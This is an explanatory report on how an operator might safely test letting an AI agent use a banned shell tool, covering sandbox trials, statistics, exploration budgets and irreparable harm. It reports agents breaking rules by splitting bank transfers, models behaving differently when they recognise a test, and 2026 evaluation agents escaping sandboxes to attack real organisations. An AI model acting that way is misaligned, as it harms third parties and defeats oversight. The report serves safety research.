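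Gao and colleagues warn that ToolMaster may be unsafe with tools that have side effects, such as changing data, because the model tends to explore what unknown tools do. They recommend strict safeguards or a sandbox where the stakes are high. The training makes the agent more likely to try a shell command to see what happens, which the permission rule was meant to prevent.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, treat exploration as a skill in its own right. They put an agent in a simulated environment with no task and up to 100 steps, and count how many checkpoints it discovers. A checkpoint is a place, an object or an action that works there. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them on average. Reinforcement learning on tasks alone made it better at tasks but reduced that share to 18.8%. In one room, the task-trained agent looked once and stopped, while an agent trained to explore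 took 49 steps and found 87% of the checkpoints.

Ye and colleagues mixed five practice runs on tasks with one run of pure exploration, which they rewarded for the checkpoints it covered. Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2% with mixed training. It reached 79.5% when the agent also explored before starting each task.

Exploring first did not always help. The untrained Qwen3-4B's score fell from 23.4% to 21.2% when it explored before acting, apparently because its notes were incomplete or misleading. Even a trained explorer's notes made a second agent perform worse when the explorer had only ten steps. Stronger models did better without special training. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the checkpoints, and its notes raised a smaller agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points. A few careless shell trials could therefore leave an agent worse informed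 than if it had run none, though this may matter less for the best current models.

Ye and colleagues also recommend permission controls, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions. They prompted their agents to keep track of which actions are reversible, but also to carry out actions and observe the results instead of assuming what they do. This is a good way to learn in a simulator that resets, but on a live server without these safeguards, the agent would discover that a deletion is permanent only after deleting something.

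Both methods let the agent choose its own trials. This may help it finish tasks, but it doesn't give the operator a fair comparison of the tools. If the agent tries the shell mainly on easy tasks, the shell will look better than it is.

### A forced trial, step by step

Suppose the operator wants to know whether the shell would beat the default tools' 80% success rate. They start by drawing 400 tasks at random from the recent log, including ones the agent failed and ones where it never requested the shell. For each task, they restore the files and services to their starting state. They won't be able to do this for every task, and should record the ones they drop, because these may be the most complicated.

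The operator then randomly assigns 200 tasks to the shell and 200 to the default tools. If the log contains several kinds of task, they can split each kind evenly between the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, such as difficulty. Every task also had a known, nonzero chance of getting each tool, so the data have full support for both. The difference between the two success rates estimates the shell's advantage without any weighting.

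Both groups use the same model, time limit and instructions, except for what the instructions say about the shell. The operator has to remove any sentence that describes the shell as unavailable. The shell group's instructions require the agent to do the main work through the shell. Otherwise, the agent could run one trivial command, such as listing a folder, and go back to its usual tools. Withholding default tools that do the same job as the shell makes it harder for the agent to do that.

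Each run uses a fresh sandbox, which the operator deletes afterwards. The sandbox should contain no real passwords or customer data and have no connection to outside systems. These limits have to be enforced outside the model, as permission rules are, because telling the agent to stay inside the sandbox does not prevent it from leaving.

After each run, the operator scores success and harm separately. The operator can check whether the agent completed the task with a test suite or a reviewer who doesn't know which tool the agent used. To score harm, the operator compares the system before and after the run and looks for deleted files, changes outside the task's scope and attempts to read secrets or leave the sandbox. With a single combined score, an agent that finished the task but deleted an unrelated folder could get the same score as one that failed. Separate scores also let the operator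 decide later how to weigh each harm against completed tasks.

Sometimes the agent will avoid the shell despite being told to use it. The operator should still count that run in the shell group and report how often this happened. Agents probably avoid the shell on particular kinds of task, so dropping those runs would undo the random assignment.

### Requiring a call and offering the tool

A forced trial measures what happens when the agent has to use the shell. It can give the opposite result from lifting the ban, which would only let the agent use the shell if it chose to.

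Suppose that, if offered the shell, the agent would use it on a fifth of tasks and choose those tasks well. The shell succeeds on 95% of them and on 70% of the rest, while the default tools succeed on 80% of both. Forcing the shell on every task gives

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%

and offering it gives

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80% = 83%

An operator who ran only the forced trial would keep a ban that makes the agent complete 300 fewer tasks a month. Running only the trial where the tool is optional can also mislead. If the agent ignores a shell that would help on most tasks, the optional trial will show little benefit, and the operator will need the forced trial to see how much the shell could help.

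If offering the shell changes nothing on tasks where the agent doesn't use it, then

effect of offering = share of tasks on which the agent uses it × average gain on those tasks

In this example, that is 0.2 × 15 points, or 3 points. An operator who observes the 3 points and the 20% can divide to get the 15. But this average gain applies only to the tasks the agent chose, and offering a tool can also change results on the other tasks. In the test of 67 tasks described earlier, giving an agent four unneeded tools may have distracted it, although the drop in success was small enough to be chance.

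The safest plan is to run three groups: one where the agent has only its default tools, one where it may also use the shell, and one where it must use the shell. Results from the second group predict what would happen if the operator lifted the ban today. Results from the third show which kinds of task the shell is good for, which the operator can then explain in the agent's instructions.

Offering a tool can also change whether an agent follows its rules. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum into several transfers. Two models received the same requests with and without a tool that could make transfers. When the tool was available, the researchers either blocked forbidden transfers or let them go through. The table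 gives the share of runs with the tool in which a model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic required before the transfer | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. In one example, a model asked to move $2,000 refused when it could only write text, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool. The paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but the detailed results show that Mistral gave rule-breaking advice on 18% of the arithmetic requests and 18% of the emergencies. Its rate for emergencies was the same with the tool.

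The comparison is also limited because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so Yu and colleagues are comparing what a model writes without the tool to what it does with it. Even so, Llama's written refusals predicted its actions very poorly. An operator should not assume an agent that describes the rules correctly will use the shell safely.

Yu and colleagues argue that counting only completed harm understates the risk. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. This gap might be partly an artefact. The design had 50 runs with blocking and 50 without, and the paper gives a sample size of 100 for this comparison. If both rates used all 100 runs, a model that behaved identically in both conditions would produce exactly this gap. Recording attempts is still sound advice, since an attempt blocked in a sandbox might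 succeed elsewhere. Both models are also old, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

### How many trials

The number of trials depends mainly on how small a difference the operator wants to detect. If the two success rates are p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

trials per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that a test of two equally good tools would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 90% and 80%, the formula gives

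7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

or about 200 trials per group. An advantage of 5 points would take about 900 per group, and one of 2 points about 6,000. This is a practical reason to force the call. If the agent uses an offered shell on only a fifth of tasks and gains 10 points on those, the overall effect is 2 points, and the operator needs about thirty times as many trials to see it.

With 200 trials per group and observed rates of 90% and 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the shell's advantage runs from about 3 to 17 points, or 300 to 1,700 extra tasks a month in the running example. Based on the log alone, the effect could have been anywhere from a gain of 2,000 tasks to a loss of 8,000. The operator therefore learns more about the shell from 400 sandbox runs than from any number of further months under the ban.

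A sandbox also lets the operator run the same task with the shell and with the default tools, which is rarely possible on live traffic. Hard tasks then count equally against both. If only the shell succeeds on 12% of tasks and only the default tools succeed on 2%, about 110 tasks are enough to detect the difference, or 220 runs instead of 400.

Repeating a few tasks many times gives less information than running the same number of trials on varied tasks. If the operator runs 20 tasks ten times each, and results from repeated runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs give only as much information as about 36 independent ones.

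Harm takes far more trials, because the operator is looking for rare events. If each trial has a probability h of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for h gives, to a close approximation,

highest plausible harm rate = 3 / n

According to the rule of three, if n trials produce no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. After 200 trials without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 150 harmful incidents a month for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 trials without harm, equal to three months of the agent's tasks. If one trial causes harm, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

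Whether 1.5% is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose the shell raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, or a tenth of a task per use on average. A harm rate of 1.5% would cancel this gain if each incident were as bad as losing about seven completed tasks. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, each incident would have to be as bad as losing 1,000. A trial with 200 runs per group can therefore support using the shell where the worst outcome is an hour of lost work, but not where one command could destroy a customer's database.

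The rule also assumes that the operator notices every harm. If the checks catch only half of harmful events, the true rate could still be about 3% after 200 apparently clean trials. The results are also weaker evidence of safety when most test tasks contain nothing to damage. If only 20 of the 200 sandboxes contain files worth protecting, only those 20 trials test whether the agent damages such files, and the harm rate on similar tasks could be as high as 14%.

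### What may not carry over to real tasks

A sandbox is never quite the same as the system it copies. A shell tested there will look less useful than it is if the sandbox lacks programs that the real server has, and safer than it is if there are no valuable data, working passwords or colleagues editing the same files. Making the sandbox more realistic improves the evidence but also increases the damage an agent could do if it escaped. Trials on live traffic avoid the copying problem but put real customers at risk. Emulated tools, whose output a model generates, are safer than a sandbox but less realistic.

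Ye and colleagues tested how well agents cope when an environment changes slightly. They made three altered versions of each of 274 tasks in a simulated household. In one they moved objects, in another they changed what the agent had to do before using an object, and in the third they added similar objects as distractions. An agent trained only on tasks did substantially worse in the altered versions. The performance of agents trained to explore dropped less, and exploring before each task helped further. An agent's success in one sandbox is therefore limited evidence that it will succeed on a server with a different layout, particularly if it doesn't check its surroundings first.

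The result also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose the shell succeeds on 96% of software builds and the default tools on 76%, while on document tasks the shell succeeds on 71% and the default tools on 81%. In a test with equal numbers of each, the shell is ahead by 5 points. If builds make up only a fifth of the agent's real work and document tasks the rest, the shell is behind by 4 points, 76% to 80%. The operator can correct for this by weighting the results for each kind of task by its share of the real work, provided the test included enough of each kind.

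Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a clean record in an obvious sandbox less reassuring.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

The case for forced trials depends on the sandbox containing the agent, and in 2026 some sandboxes failed to do so. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Also in July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

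These were tests of hacking ability, in which an agent has reason to attack something, so they don't measure how often an agent would leave a sandbox while fixing ordinary software. But they show that a trial can harm people who never agreed to take part, and that the operator has to count escapes as harm, along with damage inside the sandbox.

Both companies stopped some of their work afterwards. Anthropic said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, after an agent in training got past a network restriction and reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced a much broader pause. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered other training,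 evaluation and use of the company's most capable models wherever they had access to tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

A pause that covers evaluation also stops forced trials. While it lasts, the developer gets no new evidence from trials about which tools the paused models can use safely, and has to rely on older models or on evidence that does not require the agent to act.

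## Small exploration budgets in production

Sandbox results may not hold on customers' systems. An operator who has finished forced trials, or who cannot copy the real environment well enough to run them, may want the agent to try the forbidden tool on a few real tasks. An exploration budget sets a limit on what may be lost or risked in these trials. The program that checks permissions can enforce the budget by tracking the running totals of losses and risks, lifting the ban for a single task when the budget allows a trial, and restoring the ban afterwards.

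### Trials, lost performance and harm

People use the term "exploration budget" for three different limits. A trial budget caps the number or share of tasks that the agent does with the tool. A loss budget caps how far the agent's results may fall below what the default tools would have achieved. A harm budget caps damage such as deleted files or leaked secrets.

An agent can stay within one of these limits and break the others. Suppose the operator in the running example allows 100 shell trials a month, a loss of 400 successes (5% of the 8,000 that the default tools would achieve) and one harmful incident. The table shows three possible months for the agent.

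| Shell results | Trials (limit 100) | Successes lost (limit 400) | Harmful incidents (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% succeed, 3% cause harm | 100 | none | 3 |
| 85% succeed, 0.5% cause harm | 2,000 | none | 10 |
| 30% succeed, none cause harm | 1,000 | 500 | none |

The timing of trials also matters. Over a whole month, 100 trials can lose at most 80 successes, which keeps the month's total within a 5% loss limit. But if the agent runs all the trials at the start and they all fail, it completes none of its first 100 tasks, which breaks a 5% limit that applies at every moment.

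A trial budget is the easiest to enforce because the operator only has to count. The operator should spend it on tools that the log doesn't cover. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, propose a method for this. It starts from an old log and identifies the actions whose results the log already predicts well. For each new task, it picks the action with the highest plausible value. If the log covers that action, the learner relies on the existing estimate, and if not, it tries the action and records the result. With K actions, of which L are well covered, the regret over T tasks grows roughly as

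ε × (T − T′) + √((K − L) × T′)

where T′ is the number of live trials and ε is the error in the log's estimates. In the running example, the operator can spend every trial on the shell. The method assumes that each action's average result is a weighted sum of the task's features, and it does not limit how much the trials may lose.

Published examples are a poor guide to how large the share of trials should be. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes internet companies that test changes on a small percentage of their traffic, and gives 10% as an example. But the company in that example, Zonlex, is fictional and is choosing the content of a web page, so the figure does not establish normal practice, especially for an agent that could delete files.

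### The limit in Conservative Bandits

Zonlex's manager wants to learn which content earns the most, but cannot let revenue fall too far at any point along the way. Wu and colleagues express this as a comparison with a learner that always uses the default option. Let μ₀ be the default's average result, μ(aₛ) the average result of the option used on task s, and α the share that the operator is willing to lose. The limit is

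μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

With α at 5% and μ₀ at 80%, the left side must average at least 76% after every task, not only at the end of the month. The limit applies to the true averages of the tools the agent chose, so bad luck with the default tools does not count against the agent.

The balance is the left side minus the right side. The operator doesn't know the shell's true average and so cannot compute the balance exactly. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. On each task it goes through these steps:

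1. Compute a lower and an upper confidence bound for each tool. Both bounds for the default are μ₀, because its value is already known. An untried tool has a lower bound of 0.
2. Propose the tool with the highest upper bound.
3. Add up the lower bounds of the tools used on all tasks so far, add the lower bound of the proposed tool, and subtract (1 − α) × μ₀ × t. The result is the pessimistic balance.
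4. If the balance is zero or more, use the proposed tool.
5. Otherwise, use the default.

If the confidence bounds are correct, the agent stays within the limit after every task. The operator chooses the probability that the bounds are wrong, for example 5%.

### Nineteen default calls for one trial

In the running example, the algorithm proposes the shell on the first task because the shell's upper bound is 100%. The pessimistic balance would be 0 − 0.76, so the agent uses the default tools instead. Each default call adds 0.80 − 0.76, or 0.04, to the balance. A shell trial, valued at its lower bound of 0, costs 0.76. The number of default calls needed to pay for one trial is therefore

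0.76 / 0.04 = 19

The agent first uses the shell on task 20. At one use every 20 tasks, 200 trials take 4,000 tasks, or about 12 days. If all 200 fail, the agent loses 160 successes, which is 5% of the 3,200 it would have had by using the default tools on all 4,000 tasks.

With a loss limit of α, the agent must make (1 − α)/α default calls for each trial of an unknown tool, whatever the default's success rate. A 5% limit therefore allows the agent to try an unknown tool on 5% of tasks, and a 10% limit allows 10%. Once results arrive, the loss limit no longer corresponds to a fixed share of trials.

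Good results reduce the amount that later trials deduct from the balance. Suppose the shell succeeds on 18 of its first 20 trials. The Hoeffding formula used earlier gives a lower bound of about 60%, so the next trial deducts 0.16, or about as much as four default calls add. The algorithm also applies the new bound to the 20 trials already run, which lowers their total deduction from 15.2 to 3.3. The difference goes back into the balance and is enough for about 70 more trials. After 200 trials with 180 successes, the lower bound is about 80.4%, and each use of the shell adds slightly more to the balance than a default call.

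If the shell succeeds on only 9 of the 20, its upper bound falls to about 75%, below the default tools' 80%, so the algorithm stops proposing it.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the Hoeffding bounds are valid for a single check and the algorithm checks on every task. The simplest formula in *Conservative Bandits*, adjusted for results between 0 and 1, gives a lower bound of only about 35% after 18 successes in 20. The next trial then requires about ten default calls.

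### Saving first or exploring as you go

An alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to use only the default until the agent's balance could cover the most an ordinary bandit method might lose, and then run that method without restrictions. If the ordinary method could lose up to 200 successes over the month and each default call adds 0.04 to the balance, the agent needs 200 / 0.04, or 5,000, default calls before its first trial.

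BudgetFirst is also more expensive in the long run. Suppose there are K alternatives to the default and n tasks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret grows as

√(Kn) / (αμ₀) for BudgetFirst

√(Kn) + K / (αμ₀) for Conservative UCB

An unrestricted bandit method has a regret of about √(Kn). BudgetFirst multiplies this by 1/(αμ₀), which is 25 in the running example, while Conservative UCB adds a separate term, which is also 25 when there is one alternative. With one alternative and 10,000 tasks, the regret comes to 2,500 for BudgetFirst and 125 for Conservative UCB. With a million tasks, it comes to 25,000 and 1,025. These formulas omit constants and logarithms that are too large to ignore when forecasting lost tasks, but the gap widens as the agent handles more tasks.

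Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that stays within the limit must, in the worst case, lose reward on the order of K/(αμ₀), so Conservative UCB is close to the best possible. In their simulations, the default succeeded half the time, one alternative was slightly better and three were worse. With a 10% loss limit, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unrestricted method.

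These findings assume that each tool's average stays fixed. If a tool's results can follow any pattern, for instance because someone is planting misleading tasks, the extra term in the bound that Wu and colleagues prove for their method rises to K/(αμ₀)², or 625 instead of 25. They don't know whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

Conservative UCB can still explore more slowly than the limit requires. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) compared it with a version that was given the true averages and so could compute the balance exactly. That version had almost the same regret as an unrestricted bandit, so most of the delay came from loose lower bounds rather than the limit itself.

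Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm uses the results the agent actually got, minus a margin for luck. It also considers every tool that the exploration budget allows, not only the most promising one. For example, an agent whose budget does not yet allow a trial of the full shell might try a shell that can only read files. Garcelon and colleagues could not prove that this reduces regret in the worst case, but the algorithm did better than earlier methods in their experiments.

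They also consider checking the limit at set intervals. If the operator checks every 1,000 tasks, the agent can run 50 shell trials first and make up for them with 950 default calls, because 950 × 0.80 = 760, which is the required 76% of 1,000. The operator learns sooner, but the earliest customers get worse service than the 5% limit suggests.

### When a failed trial costs 100 tasks

In the calculations so far, a failed trial has cost one uncompleted task. Suppose instead that it sets the operator back by 100 completed tasks, perhaps because staff have to rebuild a server. The worst result of a trial is now −100, so a trial costs 100.76, and the number of default calls needed to pay for it is

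100.76 / 0.04 = 2,519

The agent could run three trials a month, so 200 trials would take more than four years. If every failure really costs this much, the shell also has to succeed on about 99.8% of tasks to match the default tools.

This calculation is an illustration that Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover, because the theorem assumes average results between 0 and 1. Running Conservative UCB unchanged on a tool whose average result could be below 0 would be dangerous. The algorithm never sets a lower bound below 0, so it would still allow a trial after 19 default calls.

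Rescaling the results to run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem by itself. On the new scale the default tools average 0.998, and a 5% loss limit again allows a trial after 19 default calls. To keep the original limit, the operator has to reduce α to about 0.04%, which raises the number of default calls required before a trial back to 2,519. This works only if losses are bounded and the operator knows the worst possible loss.

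### Different tasks and lasting effects

Conservative UCB treats all tasks alike, but Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues' *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets a tool's value depend on the task. The paper assumes that the average result is a weighted sum of features of the task and the tool, with unknown weights. Before each trial, the algorithm finds the weights, among those still plausible given the data, that make its trials look worst. It runs the trial only if, with those weights, the total, including the known results of the default calls, would still meet the limit. The caution adds a constant amount to the usual regret, regardless of the number of tasks.

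Where the agent explores depends on how well the default tools work. Suppose they succeed on 95% of file edits and 50% of software deployments. With a 5% loss limit, each file edit made with the default tools adds 0.0475 to the balance. A worst-case shell trial subtracts 0.475 on a deployment and 0.9025 on a file edit. It therefore takes ten default file edits to offset a trial on a deployment and 19 to offset one on a file edit.

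It makes sense to explore where the default tools do badly, because there is more to gain. But the customers who need deployments then bear most of the losses, and a bad shell command may also do the most damage during a deployment. The guarantee also assumes that the shell's value is close to a weighted sum of the features. If it isn't, the agent may break the limit without the operator noticing.

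Bandit methods also assume that a trial affects only the current task, but a shell command can change what the agent finds in later steps and tasks. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an action can look safe in a single step and still lead to a situation where even the default does badly. Suppose a shell command upgrades a software library and the default tools' success rate drops to 60%. Each default call now lowers the balance by 0.16 instead of raising it by 0.04, so an agent that returns to its default tools to recover the loss will fall further behind.

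Their algorithm therefore builds a pessimistic model of the environment and uses it to estimate the results of all the policies the agent has followed. The analysis assumes that the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, whatever policy it follows, so it does not cover damage that no later action can repair. As a precaution, operators can restore the environment after each trial where possible, so that the next task starts with a working system.

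### A limit for every task

A limit on the running total of an agent's results lets good results on earlier tasks make up for a risky trial. If the trial fails, the customer whose task it was gets no benefit from those earlier successes. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter limit, requiring the expected result of every episode, or complete task, to stay above a threshold. Good results from earlier episodes don't count toward it.

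At each step, the StepMix algorithm randomly follows either the default policy or an exploratory one. It chooses the exploratory policy more often as the evidence improves, provided that a pessimistic estimate of the episode's result stays above the threshold.

If each task takes one tool call and the threshold is 76%, the agent can start by using the shell with a probability of 5%, because

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 0% = 76%

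Longer tasks leave less room for exploration. Suppose a task takes ten calls, the shell always fails, and a single failed shell call ruins the task. An agent that used the shell on 5% of calls would have a success rate of only 48%. To stay at 76%, it could use the shell on no more than about 0.5% of calls.

Random choices also give the log support for the shell, so an operator who records the probability of each choice can apply the inverse-propensity estimator described earlier to the results. Conservative UCB's choices follow entirely from past data, so its log contains no such probabilities.

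But the threshold applies to the expected result before the random draw. Once the draw assigns the shell to a particular customer's task, the chance of success may be far below 76%.

### Limits on actual costs

An operator might prefer a limit on actual results to a limit on average results. Garcelon and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee this for rewards, because even the best possible policy sometimes gets poor results by chance. For example, an agent that uses only the default tools, which succeed 80% of the time, has about a 13% chance of completing fewer than 76 of its next 100 tasks.

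What an algorithm can do is keep the probability of a bad result low. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, a paper from August, give a method for actions that vary in strength, such as the dose of a drug. Let g be the strength, from 0 to 1, τ the highest acceptable cost, δ the accepted probability of exceeding it, and κ a measure of how widely costs vary. The action is acceptable if

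g × (expected cost + κ × √(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

The learner doesn't know the expected cost or reward, so it uses the highest plausible estimate of each. The high reward estimate encourages it to explore within the limit.

Suppose full shell access causes an average of one hour of repair work per task, κ is two hours and the limit is four hours. A rule based only on the average would allow full access. With δ at 1%, the expression in brackets is about 7.1 hours, so the operator must reduce access to 57% of full strength. Even then, as many as 100 of the month's 10,000 tasks could exceed the limit. Lowering δ to 1 in 10,000 would reduce access to about 42%.

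In Dragazis and Pacchiano's simulations, actual costs exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds under their method. Under a method that limited only the expected cost, they exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the limit. The difference is large, but the simulations met the assumptions of Dragazis and Pacchiano's method: extreme costs were very rare, an action's strength scaled both its average cost and the variation in that cost, and an action of strength zero was safe.

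Shell access fits these assumptions badly. An operator can limit how long a command runs or which folders it can reach, but halving the running time does not halve the damage from a command that deletes a database in the first second.

### A shared harm budget for agents

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a harm budget to language-model agents. Its system, TAS, focuses on rare but severe harm, known as tail risk. Each task starts with 20 points, shared across its steps. Before each step, TAS generates 200 possible outputs for the proposed action and scores each for harm. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving the very worst the most weight, and compares the result with the points left.

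If the step fits the budget, the agent takes it and TAS subtracts the step's points from those remaining. If it doesn't fit, TAS rejects the step and asks for another action. After several rejections, TAS ends the task with a safe standard reply. An agent that takes a few moderately risky steps can therefore take less risk later, even if each step would have passed if checked on its own.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS on attacks that try to make an agent follow malicious instructions. In one benchmark, averaged over four models, it reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 77% to 45%. For indirect attacks, where the instructions arrive through material the agent reads, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. Performance without an attack stayed about the same (62% before and 64% after), but the system needed 2.34 times as much computation. The paper's text reports average improvements of 47.95%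 and 70.25%, but its own averages imply reductions of about 41% and 39%.

A harm budget is reliable only if its scores are, and TAS bases its scores on fixed rules and a language model's judgement, not on observed damage. The rules depend heavily on a tool's name. Under the rules alone, an irreversible call to a tool named "shell" scores at least 13.2 points against a budget of 20. Renaming the same tool "execute_shell" raises the score to at least 26.4, more than the entire budget, because "execute" and "shell" are both on the list of dangerous terms.

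TAS only blocks calls and does not explore. An operator could still use it to screen individual commands during a live trial, alongside separate limits on trials and lost performance.

### Users who did not choose the trial

Even the strictest of these limits can be unfair to the people whose tasks the agent uses. Wu and colleagues' limit protects the company's revenue, and in Kazerouni and colleagues' account a manager decides how much to risk. Neither gives a say to the customers who would lose their work. If the operator spreads 200 trials at random over 10,000 tasks, a customer who submits ten tasks has about an 18% chance of being in at least one trial, and some customers will be in several. A cap on trials per customer would spread the risk more evenly, but customers would still not have agreed to it.

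Defenders of live trials can reply that customers did not choose the ban either, even though fewer of their tasks get completed if the shell would have done better. Customers already experience other changes they did not choose, such as a switch to a new model or the frequent retraining that Cursor describes. This argument is reasonable for trials in which the worst outcome is an ordinary failure, but much weaker for a tool that the operator banned because it was dangerous.

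Asking for consent answers the objection more directly. The operator has to name the tool, explain what could go wrong and leave customers who refuse with the same service as before. A general clause in the terms of use doesn't meet these requirements. Asking for consent also slows learning. If customers who account for a fifth of the tasks agree, and the 5% loss limit has to hold for them as a group, 200 trials at the opening rate take two months instead of 12 days.

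The results also describe only the customers who agreed. These customers may have simpler tasks or better backups than other customers, so the operator should be careful about lifting the ban for everyone. A customer cannot consent for other people whose data are on the same system.

The operator can also confine trials to low-stakes tasks, where the agent can start again with the default tools if the shell fails. If the operator's checks catch 75% of failures and a failed attempt leaves the system unchanged, the worst-case success rate is 0.75 × 80%, or 60%, instead of zero. Four default calls are then enough to offset each trial, instead of 19, and most of the customers affected lose only some time.

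This is probably the best place to start, but it doesn't show how much harm the shell would do on high-stakes tasks. Even for low-stakes tasks, a few harmless trials give only a loose upper bound on the rate of harm, by the rule of three.

Compensation makes the operator, who benefits from the results, pay for the losses that learning causes. In the example with 200 trials, the operator would have to pay for at most 160 lost successes, and would have a reason to avoid wasteful trials. But compensation works only when someone notices the loss and money can make up for it. A refund may be enough for a failed file edit, but not for a leaked medical record, because the record cannot be made private again.

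## When a single trial could do irreparable harm

The exploration budgets described so far depend on knowing the most damage a trial can do. If a failed shell command ruins one task, or even 100, the agent can make up the loss with enough ordinary work. Irreparable harm is damage that no later action can undo or make up for. If a single trial could cause it, most of the theory behind exploration no longer applies.

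Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, trace the problem to the habit of favouring options that might turn out well. This works only if later gains can offset early mistakes, and a self-driving car that has killed someone cannot make up for it by driving well afterwards. Researchers usually make assumptions under which a learner can recover from any mistake and so can safely try everything. In bandit problems, they assume that every action's average result stays within fixed limits. Where actions change the agent's surroundings, they assume either that the environment resets after each task or that the agent can get from any situation to any other.

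The assumption can also enter through how researchers score an agent. Some compare its results with the best it could still achieve from its current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this method counts an agent that has already ruined everything as a success, because all its remaining options are equally bad.

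### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with no way back. In Liaw and Plaut's version, one action is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad.

The agent has no evidence about which action leads to Hell. Suppose it picks the first action with probability q. It ends up in Hell with probability q if the first action is the bad one, and with probability 1 − q if the second is. One of these probabilities is always at least 50%, so no method can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding Hell. The agent learns which action is bad only after its first choice, when it can no longer use that information.

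Plaut and colleagues group approaches to this problem by their assumptions. Some researchers assume that every error is recoverable. Others give the agent knowledge in advance, such as a list of catastrophic actions or one policy known to be safe. The remaining approach lets the agent ask a mentor, meaning a person or trusted system that can act or decide in its place.

The operator in the running example doesn't have to gamble, because the agent can always use its default tools.

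### Committing and abstaining

Liaw and Plaut study this choice. For each task, an agent either commits, which means acting on a plan it already has, or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0, while committing scores at most 1 and has no lower limit. In the running example, abstaining would mean using the default tools, and committing would mean using the shell, scored by how much better or worse it does than the default tools.

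An agent that abstains scores 0 whether committing would have gained 1 or lost a million, so it learns nothing about committing from that score. Similarly, it learns nothing about a forbidden tool from a month under the ban.

The model represents each task as a list of numbers and measures a task's unfamiliarity by its distance from a task on which committing is known to help. Results can change by at most L per unit of distance, the same kind of limit that Khan and colleagues use.

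Liaw and Plaut prove in Theorem 4.1 that when the average distance of a task is infinite, then for some pattern of results, any agent that always commits on its first task has infinite expected regret. The average can be infinite even though each task's distance is finite. For example, half of the tasks could be at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many groups.

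To prove this, Liaw and Plaut let the result of committing be 1 − L × distance. The loss on the first task is then at least L × distance − 1, and its average is infinite. Regret on later tasks is never negative, so it cannot reduce the total. The same argument works if the agent commits with a fixed probability or first abstains for a fixed number of tasks. An agent that sent a random 5% of tasks to the shell, however unfamiliar they were, would therefore also have infinite expected regret.

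This result holds only if there is no limit to how unusual a task can be or how large a loss it can cause. If an operator knows that the worst possible loss is a million tasks, the expected regret of a first trial is finite, though it may be far more than the operator can tolerate.

Theorem 4.2 covers the opposite problem, in which every task is too unfamiliar to try safely. Suppose there are T tasks, all at distance T. A coin toss places the agent in either a good world, where committing always gains 1, or a bad world, where it always loses L × T − 1. The agent sees only zeros until it first commits, so it cannot tell beforehand which world it is in.

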